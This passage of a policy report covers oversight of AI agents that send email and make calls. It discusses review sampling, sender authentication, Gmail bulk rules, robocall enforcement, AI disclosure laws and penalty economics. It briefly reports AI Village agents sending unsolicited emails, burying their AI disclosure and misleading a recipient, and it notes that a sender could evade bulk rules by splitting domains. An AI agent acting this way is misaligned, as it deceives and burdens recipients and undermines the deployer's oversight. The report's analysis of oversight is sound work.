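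All of this assumes that every message can be selected. At TD Private Client Wealth, 691 employees' email accounts bypassed the firm's review process at some point between 2013 and 2022. The Wealth Advisor reported that the firm had not added 43% of new employees to the review queue within five days of their start date, and that 34 people went unmonitored for more than a year. A larger sample would not have helped, because their emails were not in the pool. A deployer can make the same mistake when it starts a new AI agent or opens a second email account. It should regularly compare the number of messages in its log with the number that its email and telephone suppliers charge for.

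The person who reads the messages should not be the one who wrote the AI agent's instructions, because that person may read an ambiguous sentence only as it was meant. MCAP let some senior staff review their own messages, so it failed to review thousands of messages properly over about seven years. FINRA fined it $125,000 in a settlement that also covered other failures of supervision. If a small company has nobody else, an outsider could read the randomly chosen messages a few times a year.

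When a reader finds a violation, the deployer should search the log for other violations involving the same version, data or task, as it would after a complaint.

### Rare, severe harm

Suppose that once a month the garden centre's AI agent tells a customer to mix two cleaning products that together release a poisonous gas. The random part of the plan has a 1.5% chance of including each of these messages, so a reader would take 67 months on average, or more than five years, to find one. By then the agent would have sent dozens, and each customer would have received the advice before anyone read it.

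Even a larger sample can easily miss a rare message that does serious harm. To have a 95% chance of seeing a single bad message among 200,000, a person would have to read 190,000 of them. A clean sample of 2,995 is good evidence against a widespread fault, but it doesn't rule out a single message that could kill someone. The number of messages a person must read depends on how rare the bad ones are, regardless of how much harm each could do.

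A filter can recognise a dangerous subject more easily than a dangerous mistake. It can hold every message about chemicals without identifying which mixtures are poisonous. If 2% of messages mention chemicals, it holds 4,000 a month, and a person would need about 67 hours to read them before they are sent. The garden centre could save most of that time by having the AI agent answer questions about chemicals only with text that an expert has approved. If the filter catches 99% of these messages and the expert makes no mistakes, one message recommending a poisonous mixture gets through about every eight years, instead of every month.

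A filter works only against dangers that somebody has foreseen. To guard against unforeseen ones, the deployer has to limit what the AI agent can do, for instance by denying it access to medical or financial records and restricting it to questions about the company's own products. If a single failure would still be intolerable, and the deployer can't block it in advance or have a person read every message that might contain it, the AI agent should not do that job.

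## Sender identity and the checks made by mailbox providers and phone carriers

Phone carriers and mailbox providers such as Gmail, as well as the deployer, can check what an AI agent sends. These carriers and providers handle billions of messages, and their employees read almost none of them. Mailbox providers use software to scan emails for suspicious text, but the rules that they and the carriers publish mainly concern whether the sender is who it claims to be and how recipients react to it.

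The email and telephone networks were not built to check who was sending a message or placing a call. Email let anyone type any address into the From line, and caller ID displayed whatever number the calling equipment supplied.

### How a domain vouches for an email

Three standards now connect an email with a domain, which is the part of the address after the @ sign:

- **SPF** (Sender Policy Framework): the domain's owner publishes a list of servers that may send its email, and the receiving provider checks whether the delivering server is on it.
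- **DKIM** (DomainKeys Identified Mail): the sending server adds a cryptographic signature, which the receiving provider checks against a key that the domain's owner has published.
- **DMARC** (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance): the receiving provider checks that the domain in the From line matches one that passed SPF or DKIM. The owner also publishes a policy on whether providers should deliver, quarantine or reject messages that fail.

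Suppose the garden centre sends its offers through a mailing service. SPF may pass only for the service's domain, not the one in the From line. If the service also signs the email with a key for the garden centre's domain, DKIM passes for that domain, and so the email passes DMARC. A fraudster's email can easily pass SPF and DKIM for the fraudster's own domain, but if it has the garden centre's address in the From line, it will fail DMARC. Google's *Top 10 Gmail sender issues* recommends a DMARC policy to stop other senders from impersonating a domain.

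None of these checks concerns what the email says. The thank-you email to Rob Pike came from a real account that the AI Village's operators had set up, so it presumably passed all of them. Emails that an AI agent sends from its deployer's mailbox will pass them too, whatever they say. But the checks make it hard for the deployer to claim that somebody else sent the email.

### Gmail's rules for bulk senders

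Google and Yahoo introduced requirements for bulk senders in February 2024, and Microsoft followed with similar ones in May 2025, according to *Google and Yahoo Bulk Sender Requirements*, a checklist from an email-software vendor. Under Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, a bulk sender is one that sends close to 5,000 messages or more to personal Gmail accounts within 24 hours. It must:

- pass both SPF and DKIM, and match the domain in the From line with at least one of them
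- publish a DMARC policy
- offer one-click unsubscribing in promotional messages, and act on requests within 48 hours
- keep its complaint rate below 0.1%, and never let it reach 0.3%

If a message fails authentication, Gmail may reject it or put it in the spam folder. Complaints reduce delivery more gradually, with fewer of a sender's messages reaching the inbox when its complaint rate is above 0.1%, and fewer still from 0.3%. A sender above 0.3% also loses Google's help with delivery problems until its rate has stayed below that level for seven days in a row. Google phased the rules in slowly and began to step up enforcement in November 2025, with temporary and permanent rejections.

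Gmail gives senders much less time to honor an unsubscribe request than the ten business days that CAN-SPAM allows. One-click unsubscribing also works well for email sent by AI agents, because the recipient's mail program sends a standard request straight to the sender's software, and no agent has to understand it.

The complaint rate also covers non-commercial messages, because Google counts anything that a recipient manually marks as spam. If a deployer's AI agent sends thousands of thank-you notes and many recipients mark them as spam, the deployer's invoices could land in the spam folder too, even if no law forbids the notes.

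Google adds up all the messages from a domain and its subdomains, and a sender that reaches the threshold once is treated as a bulk sender from then on. An AI agent that runs out of control for one afternoon could permanently change its deployer's status. A deployer could try to avoid the rules by spreading its email over many domains. Fifty domains sending 4,000 messages a day each would send 200,000 a day without any of them becoming a bulk sender, though Gmail's filters may still detect the pattern. Senders of unsolicited sales email seldom reach the threshold anyway, according to GMass, which sells software for mass email. Google also exempts messages to Workspace accounts, the paid accounts that many businesses use, so an AI agent that writes only to companies may largely escape these rules.

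### Testing the complaint rate on AI agents

If an AI agent sends 300 messages in a day and one recipient complains, its complaint rate is 0.33%, which is over Gmail's upper limit. The table compares a sender whose recipients complain about one message in 1,000 with another whose recipients complain about one in 100. It assumes that complaints are independent.

| Messages a day | One complaint as a share | Chance of reaching 0.3% on a given day, if the true rate is 0.1% | Same chance, if the true rate is 1% |
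|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2% | 5% | 39% |
| 300 | 0.33% | 26% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 8% | 99.7% |
| 5,000 | 0.02% | 0.02% | almost 100% |

Even the bad sender receives no complaints on three days in five when it sends 50 messages a day. The fairly good sender exceeds the limit about once every four days when it sends 300. The daily rate becomes reliable only at around 5,000 messages a day, which is a good reason to apply it only to bulk senders.

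A smaller deployer can add up complaints over a longer period. It needs about 5,300 messages to distinguish a true complaint rate of 0.1% from one of 0.3%, with a 5% chance of error either way, and should investigate if those messages draw ten or more complaints. An AI agent that sends 300 messages a day takes 18 days to send 5,300 messages. The deployer should still read each complaint as it arrives.

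More data does not help when recipients have a reason to object but don't report the message as spam. Guido van Rossum replied "Stop", which Gmail would not have counted as a complaint unless he had also marked the message as spam. A recipient who believed that Heifer International had validated the AI Village's benefits tool knew of no reason to complain. Messages that go straight to the spam folder rarely attract complaints, so a sender's complaint rate can fall just because fewer people see its messages.

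For these reasons, a low complaint rate is weak evidence that an AI agent's messages are accurate or lawful. A sudden increase in complaints is more useful, especially if the deployer can tell which campaign caused it. Google's feedback-loop dashboard shows senders which campaigns recipients have marked as spam. A deployer could also label its messages by AI agent and version, then read a larger sample from any group with unusually many complaints.

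### How carriers sign and trace calls

Telephone carriers have a counterpart to DKIM called STIR/SHAKEN, which most US carriers had to adopt on their internet-based networks by June 2021. The carrier that puts a call on the network attaches a signed statement of what it knows about the caller. The signature travels with the call, and the recipient's carrier verifies it before deciding whether to connect the call, block it or display a warning. The FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2024) describes the three levels of this statement, known as attestation:

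| Level | What the signing carrier vouches for |
|---|---|
| A, full | It knows the customer and has verified the customer's connection with the number displayed |
| B, partial | It knows the customer but has not verified the number |
| C, gateway | It has no relationship with the caller, as with many calls from abroad |

A call that an AI agent makes from its deployer's own number can properly receive an A-level attestation. No attestation level indicates whether the voice is human or whether the caller is telling the truth.

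When a suspicious call gets through, an industry group led by the trade association USTelecom can trace it. The group asks the recipient's carrier which carrier handed over the call, then repeats the question with each earlier carrier until it reaches the one where the call began. Every carrier must answer within 24 hours. In November 2026 the FCC cut off eight carriers that had ignored several of these requests and gave all other carriers two days to stop accepting calls from the eight, according to Telecompaper's *FCC blocks eight providers for robocall traceback violations* (2026).

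Carriers must also register in the Robocall Mitigation Database and describe how they keep illegal calls off their networks. Other carriers must refuse calls from any carrier not listed there. The database's weakness is that carriers write their own entries. Kelley Drye's *Important “Robocall” Regulatory Updates* (2026) summarises changes that took effect in February 2026, including higher penalties for false information and a channel for reporting deficient entries. The FCC also required carriers to recertify their entries every year, but had to postpone this for procedural reasons. Law360's *49 AGs Give FCC Tips On Strengthening Robocall Database* reports that 49 attorneys general were still suggesting improvements in November.

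### Lingo Telecom and the cloned voice of President Biden

The calls that imitated President Biden's voice before the January 2024 New Hampshire primary carried valid signatures. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had hired a firm called Voice Broadcasting, which used equipment from a related company, Life Corporation. Life passed many of the calls to the carrier Lingo Telecom, which put them on the public network. The number displayed belonged to the household of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party, who was running a campaign for Biden and knew nothing about the calls.

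Lingo originated 3,978 of the 9,581 calls and signed all 3,978 at level A. It first told the FCC that its equipment had done this "inadvertently", and later that it had verified the number through its contract with Life. The verification was a one-page form from July 2021 on which Life had confirmed, for all its future calls, that it would identify its customers and had a verified connection with the numbers they used. Lingo did not check whether this was true for the number it signed.

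The FCC found that a carrier cannot use a blanket form to transfer its whole duty to a customer. It proposed fining Lingo $2 million, $1,000 for each of the 2,000 calls the FCC had verified. The Record's *Telecom company hit with $1 million penalty over AI-generated fake Biden robocalls* reports that Lingo settled for $1 million and agreed to a compliance plan that included vetting its customers and the carriers that send it traffic.

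Lingo's defence resembles DISH's argument that it had told its retailers to obey the law. Both companies relied on a general promise from a business they could have checked. A deployer that hires a calling service should expect the same objection if its only precaution is a signed form.

It is less clear how much a correct signature would have helped. Lingo knew who Life was but not whether it had the right to use the number, so level B would have been accurate. The FCC argued that the false A made other carriers less likely to block the calls or flag them as suspicious. But carriers connect many calls with a B, and neither level would have revealed the imitation. Tracing was reasonably fast, and the FCC sent Lingo a cease-and-desist letter 16 days after the calls, but the primary had been over for two weeks by then.

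### The FCC's measures of 2026

Carriers that originate calls already have to know their customers, but the FCC has never specified how. In April 2026, the FCC's *Advanced Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2026) proposed borrowing from the rules that banks follow to prevent money laundering. A carrier would obtain each new or renewing customer's name, physical address, government identification number and a second telephone number. For customers who make many calls, it would also record the purpose of the calls and the internet addresses they come from, and verify the customer with documents such as company registration records.

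The FCC also proposed a base penalty of $2,500 per illegal call for carriers that fail in this duty. For 2,000 calls like Lingo's, the total would be $5 million. According to Mondaq's *FCC Sets Comment Deadlines in the Expanded Know Your Customer Rulemaking Proceeding* (2026), the comment period ended on 27 July, and the FCC does not seem to have adopted the rules since. In May, the FCC separately proposed requiring carriers to vet the carriers they accept calls from.

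Penalties of this size would give carriers a strong reason to question anyone who wants to connect an AI agent to the telephone network. Some honest deployers would have trouble giving satisfactory answers, because the FCC tentatively regards a virtual office, a newly created website and a recent email address as warning signs, and a new company that runs mostly on AI agents could easily have all three. The FCC is also considering whether carriers should verify customers again when their traffic changes. This would be useful with AI agents, since a sudden jump from 100 calls a day to 4,500 may be the first sign of a fault.

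Other measures govern how companies obtain telephone numbers. In February the FCC published a rule for internet-telephone companies that get numbers directly instead of through another carrier. Holders of older permissions must now certify, as new applicants already did, that they will not knowingly use the numbers to assist illegal robocalls, as the law firm Wiley explains in *FCC Imposes New Requirements on VoIP Service Providers with Direct Access*. In March the FCC proposed similar duties for every company that receives numbers, even indirectly. In November it adopted further certification requirements meant to protect national security, according to Telecompaper's *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones*. Mack (2026) reports in *FCC bans Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers* that the FCC also barred China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom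 from direct access to American numbers that month.

The March proposal matters most for AI agents. A deployer will usually rent numbers from a calling service, which may have rented them from another company. Each extra company makes it harder to find out who is using a number, and the companies renting it out may not know that the caller is an AI agent.

### Callers who pass as people

In September 2025 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, fined two energy companies a total of £550,000 for automated marketing calls without consent. According to the ICO's *Warning over robo calls as energy firms fined half a million pounds* (2025), staff abroad used "avatar" software to play lines recorded by voice actors, and the people they rang thought they were talking to Jo, Helen or Ian from the UK. The ICO treated the calls as automated even though the software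 was not AI and a person chose each line.

These cases also show that complaints can reveal little when recipients do not know what they are dealing with. Green Spark Energy made 9.5 million calls and received 497 complaints, or one in about 19,000. Home Improvement Marketing made 2.4 million and received 274, or one in about 8,800. Both rates are far below the lower of Gmail's limits, one in 1,000. The comparison is rough, because complaining to a regulator takes more effort than pressing a button and many people probably didn't answer the calls. But the ICO's head of investigations, Andy Curry, said that the software makes automated calls harder for the public to recognise and report.

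The ICO advised people to listen for pauses before each reply, irrelevant answers to unusual questions, and different callers with identical voices. This advice will not help much against an AI agent, which can answer an unusual question and use a new voice for every call. People who cannot recognise an AI agent by listening depend on the caller to tell them.

In August 2024 the FCC proposed requiring callers to tell people, when asking for their consent, that it covers AI-generated calls, and to disclose the use of AI at the start of each call. Saunders and Carter (2024), in *Reply Comments in Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers*, supported the idea for a narrower group of calls. Writing for the National Consumer Law Center and other groups, they wanted disclosure when an AI holds a conversation, clones a particular person's voice or falsely claims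 to be calling from a certain business or government body. They saw no need for it when a synthetic voice reads out an appointment time that a person has entered, since a recording would do the same. An AI agent that talks on the telephone would almost always fall into the first group. The FCC does not seem to have adopted the proposal, though Utah has a law that requires a spoken disclosure at the start of some conversations with AI.

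Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. Violations can bring fines, which for a large company can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The duty clearly covers an AI agent that holds a telephone conversation. Whether it covers a single unsolicited email is debatable, because the recipient may not have interacted with anything before replying. The same article requires developers to mark synthetic content in a form that software can detect. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market more time to meet the marking requirement, but not the duty to inform people.

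Many companies will be reluctant to disclose that they are using an AI agent unless they have to. In a field experiment published in 2019, the marketing researcher Xueming Luo and colleagues had a financial company offer loans by telephone to more than 6,200 customers. A chatbot that did not say it was a machine sold as well as proficient human staff. When it disclosed this at the start of the call, sales fell by almost 80%. People may be more used to AI now, so the loss could be smaller. But a company that discloses could still lose sales to competitors that don't, which is an argument for making disclosure compulsory.

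### Identities for AI agents

A notice such as "I am an AI assistant" describes the kind of sender but doesn't identify who is responsible, and anyone can write it or leave it out. Researchers have therefore proposed identities that others can verify. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan and colleagues proposed giving each running copy of an AI system an identifier that people dealing with it could use to look up information such as its past incidents. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), South and colleagues described digital credentials that record which person an AI agent acts for and what that person has allowed it to do. These credentials would build on the standards that already let people log in to one website with an account from another.

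Engineers are already applying a simpler version to web traffic. Under a scheme called Web Bot Auth, an AI agent's software signs each request to a website, and the site can check the signature against a published key. This could have helped when the AI Village's agents moved from email to strangers' software projects, because the sites hosting those projects could have recognised the agents and limited what they posted.

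Email already has most of the tools needed to identify messages sent by AI agents. A deployer could give each agent its own address at the company's domain, sign its messages with DKIM, and add a standard header line stating that no person reviewed the text. Mailbox providers could then label these messages or let people filter them, without having to detect AI-written text, which is hard to do reliably. But a deployer gains little from adding the line if many people use it to block the deployer's email, so the line would probably become common only if providers or regulators required it.

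Evidence on whether current AI agents identify themselves is thin. The 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 products by academic researchers, found that most had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI. The survey relied largely on developers' public documents, so some of these products may disclose it in practice. In the AI Village, the email to Pike and the note to OE Global both included this disclosure, but only at the end. A recipient should not have to read six paragraphs to learn that the sender is an AI, and someone who hangs up early on a phone call would never hear a disclosure that comes last.

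### The objection that only honest senders identify themselves

Dishonest senders can pass most of these checks. A spammer can register a domain and set up SPF, DKIM and DMARC in an hour. Caller authentication has reduced some kinds of false caller ID but has not fully stopped scam calls, particularly those made from overseas or through chains of resold numbers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Weighs Efforts to Address Robocalls as Industry Pushes Back* (2026).

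Even a true identity is of limited use if the sender can discard it. In July 2026 the ICO fined Thermotech Wall and Loft Surveys £240,000 for making 575,000 calls in six months, many with avatar software, to people on the UK's do-not-call list. One recipient complained that the caller changed the last four digits of its number whenever they blocked it. The ICO's *Two home improvement companies fined £370,000 for nuisance calls targeting vulnerable people* (2026) quotes messages between a director and an overseas call centre about using the forbidden numbers "until we get pinged and then close and repeat". They planned to continue under a new company.

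Identification can still make this strategy more expensive. Suppose that a provider blocks a sender after k complaints, that a share c of recipients complain, that each message earns g, and that a new identity costs F. The sender gets out about k ÷ c messages before the block, so discarding identities pays when

g × k ÷ c > F

If a provider blocks a domain after ten complaints, each message earns one cent and a new domain costs $10, a sender can profit by replacing blocked domains as long as fewer than 1% of its messages draw complaints. If identity checks raise the cost of a new domain to $100, the complaint rate must stay below 0.1%. Crude spam becomes unprofitable first, while a sender that deceives people well enough to avoid complaints can continue for much longer. AI agents could help such senders by writing more convincing messages and by setting up new domains and companies. The FCC's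 proposal to check company records and physical addresses would raise the cost of a new identity in a way that software cannot easily reverse.

The objection is therefore largely right about fraudsters, but most deployers of AI agents are not fraudsters. The AI Village's operators never hid who they were, and the garden centre whose AI agent emails 4,500 strangers wants people to know its name. A business like that cannot discard its domain after every campaign, because its customers and suppliers use it. If recipients mark the agent's messages as spam, the business's order confirmations may stop arriving too, and customers will tell its staff, even if the staff have never read one of the agent's emails.

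## Whether penalties have changed senders' behaviour

A business that can no longer reach its customers by email notices within days. A legal penalty costs it nothing unless somebody discovers the violation, proves it and collects the money, so a sender that expects to escape most of the time will discount the penalty. Economists who follow Gary Becker's 1968 work on crime and punishment therefore argue that the penalty for each proven violation should be larger than the harm:

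penalty = harm ÷ chance that a violation leads to payment

Suppose that an illegal call does $1 of harm and that the caller ends up paying a penalty for one such call in four. A $1 penalty then costs the caller an average of 25 cents per call, so a caller that earns 60 cents from each will continue. A $4 penalty raises the average cost to $1, and that caller would lose money. A caller that earns $1.50 per call would still go ahead unless the penalty exceeded $6. Some economists accept such calls because each is worth more to the caller than the harm it does to the recipient. But people who have refused calls may not want a company to be able to buy the right to ring them.

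### The price of a call in the DISH case

Judge Myerscough found about 66 million violations in the government's case against DISH. At the maximum of $10,000 each, the penalty could have reached $660 billion, which Judge Easterbrook, on appeal, thought "would be impossible to justify". Myerscough had awarded $280 million, or about $4 a call. Easterbrook reasoned that if an unwanted call does even $1 of harm, the multiplier is around three, which is probably constitutional.

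The appeals court set aside the award against DISH because Judge Myerscough had fixed it at 20% of the company's annual profit. Only two of the statutes involved let a court consider the defendant's wealth, and neither makes wealth the sole factor. The court told her to start from the harm and then multiply it to account for violations that go undetected.

DISH settled in December 2020 for $210 million, or about $3.18 per violation, so the courts never decided how much harm a call does or what share of illegal calls leads to payment. The federal share of $126 million was more than all earlier TSR violators combined had paid the government, according to the Department of Justice's *DISH Network to Pay $210 Million for Telemarketing Violations*. The other $84 million went to California, Illinois, North Carolina and Ohio. The figures in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of Illinois'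 *Stipulated Order for Monetary Judgment* (2020) show that each plaintiff received exactly 75% of its original award. DISH and the states also agreed that the states' share included no multiplier. The final sum was therefore a discount on a figure derived from DISH's profits.

Under the formula, $3.18 is enough to offset $1 of harm only if at least 31% of illegal calls lead to payment. Delay weakens the penalty further. The government sued in 2009, and at 7% interest, paying a dollar eleven years later is equivalent to paying only 48 cents at the start. DISH's 2009 agreement with the states had cost it less than two days' profit, based on the profit level that Myerscough later used. That may help explain why the agreement changed nothing, as DISH's co-founder described it.

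### From $1,200 a call to ten cents an email

The largest penalty the FTC has obtained under CAN-SPAM is $2.95 million, from the security-camera company Verkada in 2024. According to the FTC, Verkada sent more than 30 million marketing emails in three years. The Department of Justice's *$2.95M Penalty and Permanent Injunction Resolves Lawsuit Against Verkada Inc* describes allegations that many emails had no clear opt-out notice or postal address and that Verkada did not honour opt-out requests in time. In 2023 Experian's consumer business paid $650,000 after the FTC alleged that its marketing emails to account holders did not clearly tell them how to opt out. Citizens Disability agreed to pay $1 million over what the FTC described as tens of millions of illegal telephone calls.

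The table divides what senders paid, or what a court ordered them to pay, by the number of messages at issue.

| Case | Amount | Messages | Amount per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer's class action against DISH | $61 million | 51,119 calls | $1,200 |
| Cyberheat | $413,000 | 642 emails | $643 |
| Government's case against DISH | $210 million | 66 million violations | $3.18 |
| Verkada | $2.95 million | over 30 million emails | under 10 cents |
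| Citizens Disability | $1 million | tens of millions of calls | under 10 cents |

The comparison is rough because some of Verkada's emails may have been lawful, and Cyberheat's affiliates probably sent more than the 642 emails the government listed. But differences in harm cannot explain a range of more than ten thousand to one, especially the gap between two cases about calls selling the same DISH service. The amount depends far more on who sues, under which statute, and whether the case settles.

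Ten cents an email is not obviously too low a penalty. If deleting an unwanted email takes three seconds and a person's time is worth $30 an hour, the email does about 2.5 cents of harm, and ten cents would be the right penalty if one violation in four led to payment. The real chance is almost certainly far smaller. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit has noted that CAN-SPAM actions are rare, and suggested that Verkada may first have attracted the FTC's attention through its poor security, which had let a hacker into customers' cameras. A company that sent the same emails but had better security might never have faced action. PolicyRisk, a site that summarises legislation, points out that CAN-SPAM does not let individuals sue, so recipients cannot make up for the lack of FTC enforcement.

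Companies can face other consequences besides a penalty. Experian also accepted a permanent injunction, according to the Department of Justice's *Permanent Injunction and $650,000 Civil Penalty Imposed on Experian Consumer Services*, and Verkada has to pay for regular outside assessments of its security. For a company that cares about its reputation, these obligations and the publicity may matter more than a penalty of ten cents an email.

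### When private lawsuits deter too much

The TCPA does let recipients sue, and they often do. Federal district courts received more TCPA cases in 2025 than ever before, according to *State of Robocalls*, a page by GetVoIP, a company that reviews telephone services. If a violation does $1 of harm, the statute's fixed $500 is the right amount only if one in 500 violations leads to payment.

The true chance may well be that low for a single unwanted text, but in a class action one plaintiff can recover for every call in a campaign. In 2019 a jury found that ViSalus, which sold weight-loss products, had made about 1.85 million illegal calls, and at $500 each the damages came to $925 million. The Ninth Circuit ruled in 2022 that such a total may be unconstitutionally severe even if $500 is a lawful amount for one call, and sent the question back to the trial court. Easterbrook, by contrast, wrote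 that a company whose penalty is enormous only because it broke the law millions of times "can't complain". A deployer whose AI agent repeats one mistake 100,000 times may therefore face a very different maximum penalty in California than in Illinois.

Most class actions settle for much less. Capital One agreed in 2014 to pay about $75.5 million over automated calls to more than 17 million people, or a little over $4 per person. The roughly 1.4 million people who filed claims received less than $40 each.

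The effect on an AI agent's deployer depends heavily on the size of the penalty it expects. In the example of 200,000 messages a month with 1,000 violations, suppose that each violation does $1 of harm and one in four leads to payment. If the penalty is $4, the deployer expects to pay $1,000 a month. A suppression check in its sending software costs less than that and is clearly worthwhile. The reading plan described earlier took 171 hours, or about $5,100 at 50 cents a minute, so it would cost more than it saved even if it prevented every violation. If the penalty is $500, the deployer expects to pay $125,000 a month, and almost any precaution is worth its cost. The deployer may also stop sending useful messages, such as appointment reminders, for fear that one will reach a reassigned number.

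Fixed damages also attract frequent plaintiffs, such as Kenneth Johansen in the Efinancial case. If defending a claim costs $50,000, a company may pay a few thousand dollars to settle even a weak one, and it learns little about obeying the law from doing so. But frequent plaintiffs also find violations that no agency would have investigated, which raises the chance of detection, otherwise the lowest part of the formula. Limiting their awards without adding public enforcement would weaken deterrence for the companies most able to respond to it.

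### Fines that nobody collects

The FCC announces large fines much more easily than it collects them. In 2019 the *Wall Street Journal* found through a records request that the FCC had fined robocallers and similar offenders $208 million over about four years and collected $6,790 (Harton, 2019). The agency explained that it must pass unpaid fines to the Justice Department, and that many of the offenders are individuals or small operations. *Report Says Most Robocall-Related Fines Are Not Being Paid* (In Compliance Magazine) gives a second figure from the same investigation, $121 million collected out of $1.5 billion since 2004. It attributes these fines to the FCC but the collections to the FTC, and seems to have mixed up the two agencies' records.

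Adding the share k of each penalty that the government collects changes the formula:

penalty = harm ÷ (chance of being caught × k)

If a call does $1 of harm, one violation in four is caught and 8% of penalties are collected, the penalty has to be $50 a call for the expected payment to equal the harm. At the FCC's collection rate of about 0.003%, it would have to exceed $120,000. The FCC may have collected some of the newer fines after 2019, so that rate is probably too low. But no court would impose anything close to $120,000 for an unwanted call, so larger fines cannot solve a collection problem of this size.

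In June 2026 the Supreme Court rejected, by eight to one, AT&T and Verizon's argument that FCC fines violated their right to a jury trial. It reasoned that nobody has to pay such a fine until the Justice Department wins a new trial in which the FCC's findings carry no weight. No interest accrues in the meantime, and the agency may not hold the unpaid fine against the company in other proceedings. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) says that more companies may now refuse to pay and wait to see whether the government sues, although the cost of a trial and the damage to their reputations will persuade some to pay anyway. The same limits would apply to the FCC's proposed penalty of $2,500 per illegal call for careless carriers. A Senate bill would let the FCC sue in its own name if the Justice Department has not done so within 120 days, according to PolicyRisk.

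### Complaints have halved, but calls have not

If penalties worked well, unwanted calls should have become rarer. The FTC's *National Do Not Call Registry Data Book* (2025) records 5.01 million complaints in the 2021 fiscal year, 2.09 million in 2024 and 2.62 million in 2025. According to Orrick's *FTC reports to Congress on National Do Not Call Registry* (2026), the FTC credits law enforcement, including its lawsuits against internet-telephone companies and suppliers of dialling software, with keeping robocall complaints below their 2017 peak.

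However, these are unverified complaints, and their number depends on how many people report calls. The FTC announced that "unwanted calls" were about 48% below their 2021 level, but only complaints had fallen that far. YouMail, which sells call-blocking software, estimates from its own data that there were between about 50 and 55 billion robocalls in each of those five years, according to Telecompetitor's *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing*. Nearly 30 billion of the 52.5 billion robocalls in 2025 were telemarketing or scams. The FTC received about 1.6 million robocall complaints that year, or roughly one for every 19,000 of those unwanted calls. With so few people complaining, a small change in their habits, or in how many calls their phones block, could affect the number of complaints as much as any prosecution.

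The number of unwanted calls has also both risen and fallen. Scam and telemarketing robocalls rose from 2.14 billion a month in 2024 to 2.56 billion a month in the first nine months of 2025, according to YouMail data in *Ringing in Our Fears 2025*, a report for the consumer group U.S. PIRG (Murray, Tracy and Mela, 2025). That was slightly above the level of 2019, the year Congress passed the law requiring caller authentication. By July 2026 the figure had fallen to 2.13 billion, according to ConsumerAffairs' *US robocall volume reaches one year high in July* (2026).

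Total robocalls hit a low in October 2025, about two months after the FCC cut nearly 1,400 telephone companies off from the American network for deficient filings about their robocall protections. The timing suggests that the cut-off may have helped, but YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.25 Billion Robocalls in June* (2026) put the monthly total about 15% above that low by June, even though the total for the previous twelve months was the lowest since November 2022. YouMail's chief executive, Alex Quilici, told AARP, an organisation for older Americans, that enforcement had removed some of the biggest callers, and that some of the decline came from scammers choosing their targets more carefully. Fewer calls therefore don't necessarily mean that scammers are deceiving fewer people.

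The security company Kaspersky classed about 67% of emails as spam in 2014 and about 47% in 2024. The total number of emails grew over that period, so the smaller share doesn't show that senders sent less spam. Better filters may also have done as much as the law to make crude spam unprofitable.

### Studies of laws and of technical measures

To find out whether a law caused a change, a researcher has to estimate what would have happened without it. In 2009, the criminologist Alex Kigerl tried to do this for CAN-SPAM with an interrupted time series, which compares the trends before and after a law takes effect. Using an archive of about two million spam emails, he found no detectable effect on the amount of spam and little sign that spammers complied better. Because the archive contained only spam, he could not tell whether legitimate companies had added opt-out links to their newsletters.

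The evidence on Canada's stricter law is more favourable but comes from a weaker study design. The email-security company Cloudmark reported that spam sent from Canada fell by 37% after the law took effect in 2014. Cloudmark compared only the months before and after, without a similar country as a control. It also found that Canadians received 29% less email of all kinds, so the law may have discouraged lawful messages too.

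The American Do Not Call Registry probably did change the behaviour of ordinary telemarketers. In a Harris survey in early 2004, a few months after enforcement began, 92% of registered people said they were getting fewer calls, though they may have remembered imperfectly or wanted to believe that registering had worked. Telemarketers may also have redirected their calls to households that had not registered. The economists Khim-Yong Goh, Kai-Lung Hui and Ivan Png later found that where more households had joined the registry at the start, more of the remaining households joined later, which is consistent with such a shift. They inferred this from registrations and did not observe the calls themselves. An AI agent with a sales quota could easily redirect its messages in the same way to people who are not yet on its suppression list.

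Technical measures have produced sharper changes than penalties. In November 2008, two internet providers disconnected McColo, a hosting company that many spammers used, and spam worldwide fell by more than half overnight. It recovered within months as the spammers found other hosts. In July 2022, the FCC told carriers to stop carrying calls from a group that had made billions of robocalls about car warranties, and it later reported that such calls had fallen by 99%. The two men it identified as the group's leaders had carried on despite court orders banning them from telemarketing. The FCC did not fine the group until a year after the block, so the fine of almost $300 million cannot explain the drop. But total robocalls stayed above 50 billion a year, so other callers apparently made up the difference.

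Gmail's requirements for bulk senders are a milder sanction than any of these, but Gmail applies them automatically to almost every message. Google reported a 65% fall in unauthenticated messages to Gmail users after it introduced the requirements in 2024. The figure is again a company's own before-and-after comparison, and a message can pass authentication and still be unwanted. Even so, the fall fits a common finding in criminology that people respond more to the certainty of a sanction than to its size.

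### Companies with something to lose

These results make more sense if we separate established companies from fraudsters. An established company has assets that a court can seize, customers who know its name and a telephone number it wants to keep, so it usually gains more by obeying the rules than by breaking them. Fraudsters have little that anyone can seize and can start again under another name, as the directors of Thermotech planned to do, so raising the fine per call makes no difference to those who will not pay it.

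In January 2025 the FCC approved a $10,000 penalty for telephone companies that file false information about their protections against robocalls. According to the PIRG report, Breezeline and Vyve, two sizeable established providers, reported in 2024 that they had fully installed caller authentication, but reported in 2025 that they had not installed it at all. Murray and colleagues suggest that the new penalty may explain such changes. If so, a fairly small fine made the companies' reports more honest but did not reduce robocalls.

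DISH is an obvious counterexample, since it was large and well advised, yet was not deterred for years. But until 2017 it had paid very little compared with its profits. It is hard to tell whether the later penalties changed its conduct, because there seems to be no public count of its illegal calls since the trial.

Court cases are also a biased sample. They cover companies that somebody caught and thought worth suing, and leave out companies that obeyed the law and fraudsters nobody could find. Most settlements add little evidence, because the defendant admits nothing. DISH was unusual in agreeing not to dispute the trial court's findings if the government had to sue again to collect what DISH owed.

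### Which kind of sender deploys AI agents

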